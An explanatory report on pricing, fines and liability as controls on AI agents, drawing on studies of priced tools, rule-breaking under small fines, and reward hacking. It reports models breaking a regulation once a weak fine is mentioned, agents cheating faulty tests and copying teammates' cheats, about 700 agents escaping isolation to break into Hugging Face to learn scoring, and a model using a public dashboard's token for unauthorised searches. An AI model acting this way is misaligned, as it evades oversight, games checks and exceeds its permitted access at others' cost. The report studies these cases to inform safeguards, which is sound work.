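In September 2026, *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, 2026) described a website that charged AI agents. Mohanadasan reported watching Claude pay. The site used x402, a protocol for collecting payment before delivering a page. According to the site's description, *Pay per crawl, live*, it shows people an explanation and sends agents an invoice. A public ledger lists the total earned and the last five paid visits.

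According to that description, the payments were made on Base Sepolia, a test version of the Base network, where Cloudflare says developers can get test dollars for free. Unless the site had switched networks by September, Claude's penny was not real money.

The test shows that an agent can complete the whole process, from receiving a price to collecting the page. It can't show that the price influenced Claude, because it didn't include a free page or a more expensive one for comparison. A better test would give many agents the same task at prices from zero to several dollars, offer a free alternative, and count how many pages they bought at each price.

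Such a test would also need to record whether the model or an add-on made the decision to pay. Cloudflare lists add-ons that handle x402 payments for agents, including one for the programming tool Claude Code. If a deployer sets an add-on to pay small charges automatically, the model may receive the page without processing the price.

### Experiments with priced tools

Few experiments have directly tested fees on AI agents. In most of the relevant experiments, one agent has a private task and a budget, and none of those described here measures whether a fee reduces the load on a shared system.

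Models respond to prices when choosing between products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found strong price effects, though these weakened when the products' customer ratings differed. Choosing a product was the whole task in those trials, whereas the price of a search is a side issue for an agent repairing software.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks with a budget of 50 units each. Every task came with about 20 tools, randomly priced between 5 and 50 units a call. Some agents got no cost information, while others saw the prices and how much they had spent so far.

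| Model | Cost information | Average spending | Stayed within budget | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 102.1 | 34.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 43.4 | 67.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 145.8 | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 38.1 | 87.6% | 48.5% |

Giving the models prices and a running total cut spending by 57% for GPT-4.1 mini and 74% for GPT-5 nano. Most of the saving came from making fewer calls, since the average price per call fell much less, from 28.2 to 24.2 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 27.8 to 20.1 for GPT-5 nano. The experiment can't separate the effects of the prices and the running total.

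GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on a third of its tasks. The informed agents also did poorly when the researchers raised or lowered the prices of the most relevant tools by up to 50%, apparently because they explored too few alternatives. Software that blocked unaffordable calls kept every task within budget. The best version also estimated the cost of the agent's remaining steps before allowing a call. With that version, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano solved 76%.

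A stated price had less consistent effects in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The study's agents answered questions using a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. The agents recognised this text as useless 97 to 100% of the time but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

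The researchers then told some agents that they had eight actions, that each call deducted 0.05 points and that a correct answer earned one point. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, still waited until the deadline to answer and did no better than when they knew only the budget. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave some weight to how useless its search results had been. Claude Haiku 4.5 began answering almost every question, whatever its searches had found.

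Haiku therefore changed its behaviour a great deal, and its success rate rose, but it seems to have treated the price as a general instruction to finish. It didn't weigh the price of another search against the chance that the search would help. For every model, whether it stopped depended on the evidence only when software removed the option to continue after the model had judged five results useless.

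In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) varied the size of a charge. In their game, 60 items of eight types arrive one at a time. When an item arrives, the player can pay a one-time charge for its type and then earns a point for that item and every later item of the same type. It usually makes sense to wait and see which types recur.

Claude Haiku 4.5 played 24 sequences of items at charges from zero to 24 points, with a limit of one, three or five purchases. When the items were coloured balls, it bought 14 to 35% of new types on first sight if they were free, but only 1 to 6% at 24 points. When the items were maths problems and a purchase meant writing a program to solve them, the charge had almost no effect, and the model bought 85 to 100% on first sight at every charge shown.

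Even with the balls, Haiku responded only partly to the charge. It had learned to wait longer before buying, but it still bought far too much. At 24 points, hardly any type recurs often enough to earn back the charge, yet with a limit of three purchases Haiku lost an average of 33 points per session, when it would have lost none by buying nothing.

The pricing test included only Haiku, and other models may do better. When purchases were free but still required code, Haiku made 99% of its purchases at first sight, while GPT-5.6 Sol made only 39% that way. But Sol's figure rose to 100% when its programs had to run and give correct answers.

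### Shared-resource games and simulated markets

Economists often study shared resources with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In one version, players can then pay to punish others, typically those who gave little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and language-model agents of 3 to 32 billion parameters in four-player, ten-round games.

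The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, the game's currency. Among the AI agents, final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model. These models are small by 2026 standards. The penalties also depended on other players' choices, whereas an operator's fee is known in advance, so agents might find a fee easier to take into account.

The central banks' larger experiments with simulated markets are under way as part of a project by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which announced the project on June 4. A poster for the project lists plans to compare them with simpler rule-based programs and explore ways to shape their behaviour. The poster doesn't mention a trading fee, though one would be a natural thing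 to test. The project doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

### Fines as permission

A charge can even increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

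One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that they hadn't known what the nursery might do about lateness, and the fine showed that the consequences were mild.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for a similar effect in 12 AI models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but an environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. In some trials the researchers also told the model that audits were random, that being caught was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400.

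The researchers ran 25 trials for each combination of model, wording and fine. They told the model either that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers (the command) or only that a regulation existed (the neutral wording). The table gives the percentage of recommendations that went to a certified supplier, for the five models with the largest reported drops under neutral wording.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine |
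|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

The effect depended heavily on the model and the wording. When the instruction was worded as a command, five of the 12 models complied every time, with or without the small fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in at least 84% of trials under both wordings, at every level of fine. Because there were so few trials, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, but the largest drops are much larger than that.

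The size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit also mattered. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, Gemini 3 Flash again obeyed the command every time. Okamoto and colleagues put the expected cost of the small fine at about $480, assuming a 20% chance of being caught, while the certified supplier cost $2,400 more. A model that only compared costs would break the rule whether the prompt mentioned the small fine or no fine at all. Yet most models obeyed the rule when no fine was mentioned.

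This is good evidence that mentioning a weak penalty can make some models less obedient, but it doesn't establish that they treat the fine as permission. The prompt gave the amount of the fine and the low chance of an audit together, so either could have caused the change. The models may also have assumed the penalty was severe until they were told otherwise, as the parents may have.

Compliance rose when the prompt said that another company had been fined. Under neutral wording with a small fine, it went from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But when a user mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance could fall to 9% or less for every model.

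If agents treat a price as permission, that is no problem for a website that sells access at a cent a page, because it is selling permission. The danger is that a small fine can also work as permission for something an operator wants to prevent, such as sharing login details. The operator would do better to prohibit the behaviour and block it where possible. For models that respond like Gemini, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the penalty out of the instructions.

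### Rejected cheats that spread

Operators can also respond to bad behaviour by rejecting its results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on the model gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code specially to pass the test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

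Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. After each cheat, the next agent saw it in the team's record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. The response varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

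Rejecting a cheat denies the agent a reward but adds no penalty. Since honest code also failed the faulty test, an agent had little to lose by trying a cheat that might be rejected. Suppose an accepted submission earned ten points and a cheat had a 1 in 172 chance of acceptance. Cheating would earn about 0.06 points on average. A fee of 0.1 points for each rejected cheat would turn that gain into a loss. The fee would deter an agent that worked out the payoffs, but the pricing experiments suggest that many agents don't.

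Rejected code also remains useful as an example, because an agent that has failed the test several times can see in the record how a teammate got past it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

One experiment came closer to testing a fine. It added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and that the teammate responsible "was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Because the note combined the reversal with the penalty, their effects can't be separated. It also gave no amount for the penalty and included no warning that the next cheat would be penalised too.

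Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early enough. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. When one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 12 cheated, and when two teammates did so, 2 cheated. But in a separate experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

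## Harms and evasions that fees do not reach

An agent or deployer that takes full account of a fee may still avoid it. The deployer can open more accounts or send the agent to a free source of the same information. The deployer can also take a risk whose worst outcome it could never pay for. No fee applies if an agent enters a system without permission.

### One user with ten accounts

Many services give each account a free allowance and charge for anything beyond it. If the allowance is 1,000 requests a day and each further request costs one cent, a deployer that needs 10,000 requests a day can avoid paying by opening ten accounts.

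| Accounts | Free requests a day | Paid requests a day | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | $90 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | $50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0 | $0 |

Each extra account saves the deployer $10 a day through its free allowance, so it is worth opening if it costs less than that to create and keep. Without a free allowance, the bill would be $100 however many accounts the deployer had. Extra accounts also get around rate limits, because ten accounts can together send ten times as many requests as one.

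Order-to-trade fees are harder to avoid by splitting activity among accounts, because the free allowance depends on the number of trades. The firm in the Oslo example sent 1,000,000 counted orders and made 10,000 trades. If it divided this activity equally among ten accounts, each would have 70,000 free orders and 30,000 chargeable ones, so the total bill would stay the same. An unequal split could raise the bill but not lower it, since one account couldn't pass its unused allowance to another.

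Exchanges also know which member sent each order, and a trading firm can't quickly create many new memberships. However, a member may be a broker that sends orders for many clients, in which case a fee reaches the client responsible only if the broker passes it on.

### Signed identities for agents

Websites have usually recognised a crawler by the name it gives or by its network address. Any program can give a false name, and unrelated customers of a cloud company may use the same addresses. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let agents sign their requests instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how this would work:

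1. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures, at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the web address.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The site applies its rules to that address, for example by counting its requests or blocking it.

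This makes it much harder to impersonate a well-behaved crawler. But if a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours and lets agents tie a signature to a single page.

The draft does not try to solve multiple accounts. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show who runs an agent or whether it is harmless, and an agent can abandon one address and set up another. A site could require a separate domain name for each identity, but a name costs perhaps $10 a year, while an extra account in the example above saves $10 a day.

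A site can make new identities less valuable by giving them a small allowance that grows as they build up a good record. If newcomers got 20 free requests a day instead of 1,000, the deployer would need 500 new identities to send its 10,000 requests free. The deployer could still create identities early and wait for their allowances to grow, and honest newcomers would also start with the smaller allowance.

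Registration could give websites more information about the agents that visit them. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card that states an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Cloudflare has proposed registries that list the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could compile a registry, and website owners could choose which ones to trust. Cloudflare gives the example of AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents. AgentCore's developers want each customer to sign its own requests, so that websites can tell the customers' agents apart.

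The card contains only what the agent's owner declares. A registry would make extra identities harder to obtain only if its compilers checked who was behind each entry, for example by asking for proof that a company exists.

### Costs to privacy and open access

Signing reduces anonymity. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could let websites track that person, so they prefer keys that represent a company or a role. But if an assistant used by millions of people signs every request with one company key, a site can't block one abusive user without blocking all the others.

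The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a US digital rights group, objects that signatures would let sites admit only bots they had approved in advance. Sites could then exclude competitors, dissidents and anyone who hadn't paid. Journalists and researchers use crawlers to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and a company under investigation has a reason not to approve them. EFF accepts that bots can overload websites and supports efforts to deal with that, but it opposes identification that makes it easy to block anyone for any reason.

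According to the draft, a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat the request differently. This is unlikely to reassure EFF, because the draft also lets each site decide how to treat unsigned requests.

In *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era*, Jackson (2026) writes that websites are responding to bots with endless CAPTCHAs and login requests, which harm people's privacy and access to the web. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has started an initiative with Cloudflare and other browser makers to find a better way to deal with bots.

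Device manufacturers could vouch for each visitor's phone or computer. Extra identities would then be expensive because each would need another device, but the requirement could shut out people with unsupported devices. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes Cloudflare as saying "we should stop" if vouching by specific manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

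Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to limit bots' requests without linking the requests to their senders. In such systems, an issuer typically checks an agent once and gives it a fixed number of tokens. The agent uses one token per request, and the site can tell that the token is valid but not who received it. The issuer still has to prevent one deployer from collecting tokens under several names. Anonymity also makes it much harder to penalise whoever sent a harmful request, so it suits reading public pages better than actions such as making payments or changing files.

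### Another way to the same information

A trader who dislikes one exchange's fee can often trade the same shares elsewhere. For the larger Norwegian companies, the main alternatives to the Oslo exchange in 2012 were Stockholm, Chi-X, BATS and Turquoise. Jørgensen and colleagues found that Oslo's share of price discovery, the process by which prices take in new information, stayed much the same after it introduced its fee. Apparently no trader had to pay the fee, so this shows only that a lenient fee needn't drive trading away.

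Traders could not avoid Canada's message fee by switching to another stock market in the country, because the fee applied to all of them. A single website cannot impose its charge on other sites, and an agent may be able to avoid the charge without leaving the site.

Suppose a shop's API charges one cent to answer a question about stock levels, and each answer costs the shop 0.01 cents. The same information is on a public web page that costs the shop 0.05 cents to serve. Reading the page costs the agent's deployer 0.2 cents in extra processing.

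| Route for one million questions | Deployer pays | Shop receives | Shop's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| API at 1 cent | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Public page | $2,000 | $0 | $500 |
| API at 0.15 cents | $1,500 | $1,500 | $100 |

If the shop charges one cent for the API, the deployer uses the page instead, so the shop earns nothing and has five times the costs. At 0.15 cents, the API is the cheapest route and both sides gain. The shop cannot charge more than the next-best route costs the deployer, unless the API offers something extra such as greater reliability.

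The shop could also apply the same charge or rate limit to automated visits to the page, but it would then need to tell agents from people, which brings back the problem of identification. Requiring everyone to log in would close the free route but would annoy customers and hide the shop from search engines. Even then, an agent might find the information in a search result, an archive or a data broker's copy.

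### Why competing operators set weak rules

Jørgensen and colleagues describe trading rules as a key tool that exchanges use to compete for orders. Brokers used to own the exchanges jointly and chose rules that suited themselves. For-profit exchanges have a reason to be lenient with the heavy users who bring them business.

Suppose a heavy trader pays an exchange $100,000 a month in fees and costs it $20,000 a month in computing. If a rule drives the trader to a rival, the exchange loses $80,000 a month, and the trader may keep harming the wider market from its new venue. No exchange wants to adopt the rule first, even if all of them would accept it if it applied to every exchange.

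Yadav (2016) argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that exchanges face a similar conflict when they discipline traders. Exchanges are the first to see a problem and have the tools to stop it, but they depend on the largest trading firms for fees and prestige. They may also be slow to halt trading because a halt can damage their reputation.

Exchanges also have some reason to keep their rules strict, because one that seems too friendly to high-frequency traders may lose other customers, according to Jørgensen and colleagues. The fee with generous exemptions was Oslo's, which the exchange designed itself, while Italy's resulted from political pressure. This is what one would expect if competition weakens rules, but two cases are very little evidence.

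A common minimum set by a regulator would help if it were specific enough. The European Union's rule on order-to-trade ratios lets each venue set its own maximum, so venues can still compete by setting a high one. The web has no equivalent requirement, so a hotel that charges agents to check its prices may lose bookings to one that doesn't.

### Penalties that exceed what the deployer owns

If an operator can't charge for harmful behaviour in advance, it may be able to impose a penalty afterwards. A penalty deters someone who weighs up the costs only if:

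*p* × *F* > *g*

To deter a behaviour, the penalty *F* multiplied by the chance of detection *p* must be greater than the gain *g* from it. If a deployer saves $5,000 by skipping a safety check and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $50,000.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain how to set a penalty using both the harm and the chance of detection. If the behaviour causes harm *h* and is detected with probability *p*, the penalty should be *h*/*p*. The expected penalty is then *p* × *h*/*p* = *h*, so people go ahead only when their gain is larger than the harm. For $100,000 of harm and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would be $1 million.

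Mistakes weaken deterrence. Let *a* be the chance that a guilty party is cleared after detection, and *c* the chance that an innocent party in the same position has to pay. The condition becomes:

*p* × (1 − *a* − *c*) × *F* > *g*

If *a* is 20% and *c* is 10%, the penalty in the first example must rise from $50,000 to about $71,400. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because good behaviour then gives less protection from punishment. Signed requests could reduce both kinds of mistake by making it harder to act under someone else's name.

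But a deployer can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If the deployer that skipped the check owns $30,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $3,000, which is less than the $5,000 it saved. Raising the official penalty above $30,000 doesn't change this. To deter the deployer, the operator would have to raise the chance of detection above $5,000 ÷ $30,000, or about 17%.

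Shavell shows that people who could not pay in full for the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. The same reasoning applies to a small company that rents enough computing power to run thousands of agents. Its owners may lose the company if something goes badly wrong, but their personal savings are usually safe.

### Yadav's argument about trading firms

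Yadav argues that automated markets make this problem severe because one firm's error can spread across many exchanges in seconds. She begins with Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' home. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 with contributing to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped by almost 1,000 points and then recovered. Yadav doubts that he could have caused it alone, but no trader of his size could have paid for such a disruption.

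She adds that a firm facing ruin even for a minor mistake may as well take bigger risks: "why not go for broke?" The invented figures below show how this could happen. In this example, the firm owns $10 million and every error is detected.

| | Simple strategy | Complex strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $1 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a serious error | 1% | 3% |
| Harm to others from an error | $50 million | $200 million |
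| Firm's expected penalty | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Expected harm to others | $0.5 million | $6 million |

After the expected penalty, the firm makes $0.9 million from the simple strategy and $1.7 million from the complex one, so it chooses the complex one. If it had to pay for all the harm, the simple strategy would make $0.5 million and the complex one would lose $4 million.

The argument is plausible, but the complex strategy also triples the firm's chance of ruin, and Yadav accepts that cautious traders may stick to simple ones. She doesn't measure how many firms take more risk because they couldn't pay for the consequences. She cites Knight Capital as a firm that could not cover the cost of its error, but the $460 million it lost was its own money, and a trading firm has a strong reason to avoid such errors whatever the law says. Her argument applies better to harm that falls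 on others, such as a price collapse that spreads to other exchanges.

An AI agent's mistakes often harm people other than its deployer. If an agent deletes a customer's files or submits thousands of false reports, its deployer may lose nothing until someone complains.

### Deposits, insurance and liability

An operator could require a deposit before it lets an agent do anything risky and keep some or all of the money if the agent causes harm. The operator wouldn't have to find the deployer or take it to court. The deposit would also make multiple accounts less attractive, because each account would need its own deposit.

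Deposits can exclude people who should be allowed in. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude some owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. In that paper, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the possible harm, which leaves part of the worst case uncovered.

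Insurance can cover a large loss for a smaller payment. Shavell's 2005 article gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only $1,000. A policy that covers $500,000 would cost $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm. Few people would choose to buy it, since most of the premium pays for losses they couldn't have covered themselves, so insurance has to be compulsory to solve the problem.

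The effect of insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe customers' precautions. If it can, it can lower the premium for customers who take them. With $500,000 of cover, a customer who reduces the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would be worth only $100. If the insurer can't observe precautions, it charges careful and careless customers the same, and insurance may make people less careful.

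An insurer could check fairly easily whether a deployer uses spending caps or requires approval before an agent deletes files, but judging whether the agent's instructions were sensible would be harder. The insurer would also have to avoid insuring too many deployers that use the same AI model, because one fault in the model could lead to claims from all of them.

Another option is to make someone with more money liable for what the deployer can't pay. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if the other party can control the behaviour. Yadav would make exchanges pay when a trader's error disrupts the market and the trader runs out of money. She also proposes that all exchanges contribute to a fund. Injured investors could claim from the fund, which would then try to recover the money from the trader.

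A shared fund weakens each exchange's incentive to prevent losses. If ten exchanges contributed equally, one that carelessly allowed $50 million of uncovered losses would pay only $5 million of them. Yadav expects the other nine to put pressure on it, but requiring higher contributions from exchanges with poor records would be more direct. She also acknowledges that exchanges would raise their fees and that investors would probably bear some of the cost.

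The best candidates to pay for harm done by AI agents are the companies that supply the model or run the agent, since many have far more money than their customers. They could also refuse certain actions or require safeguards. But a supplier that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might stop serving small businesses, and it often can't see what permissions a customer has given an agent.

Penalties can also apply to a risky act before any harm occurs. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a regulator can penalise a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank instead of waiting for a spill. If an act has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and the regulator always detects the act, a $10,000 penalty is enough to match the expected harm. A company with $100,000 can pay that but not the full $1 million. For AI agents, the risky act might be giving an agent power to delete a client's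 records without a backup or human approval. The operator or regulator must detect this and estimate the danger, which is harder than measuring damage afterwards.

Penalties should also increase with the seriousness of the behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people may choose between a smaller and a larger offence. If an operator takes a deployer's whole deposit for a minor breach, the deployer has less reason to avoid a serious one. Very small penalties carry a different risk with AI agents, since some models seem to treat them as permission.

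Payment can't undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records. When the possible harm is also greater than anyone involved could pay for, the operator has to rely mainly on prevention, including hard caps, approval before dangerous actions and a working kill switch.

### Access without permission

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

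Any fee Hugging Face charged for ordinary requests would not have applied to the attack, because the agents were not using the service as customers. A penalty on each agent's own score might also have had little effect on agents that were already willing to fail for the benefit of the group.

A penalty on the deployer is more promising. A company as large as OpenAI can pay substantial damages, so it has a financial reason to isolate its agents properly and monitor them. But deterrence still depends on detection, and an agent that enters a system without permission may leave no account name or invoice. So the system's owner needs its own access controls and monitoring, whatever the deployer has promised.

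A high price for permitted access may make agents more likely to use unauthorised access. Claude Mythos 5 paid no fee when it searched a state agency's database with a public dashboard's token. With a small budget and an easy way to pay, it might have bought the search instead. Neither would have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for information that was not for sale.
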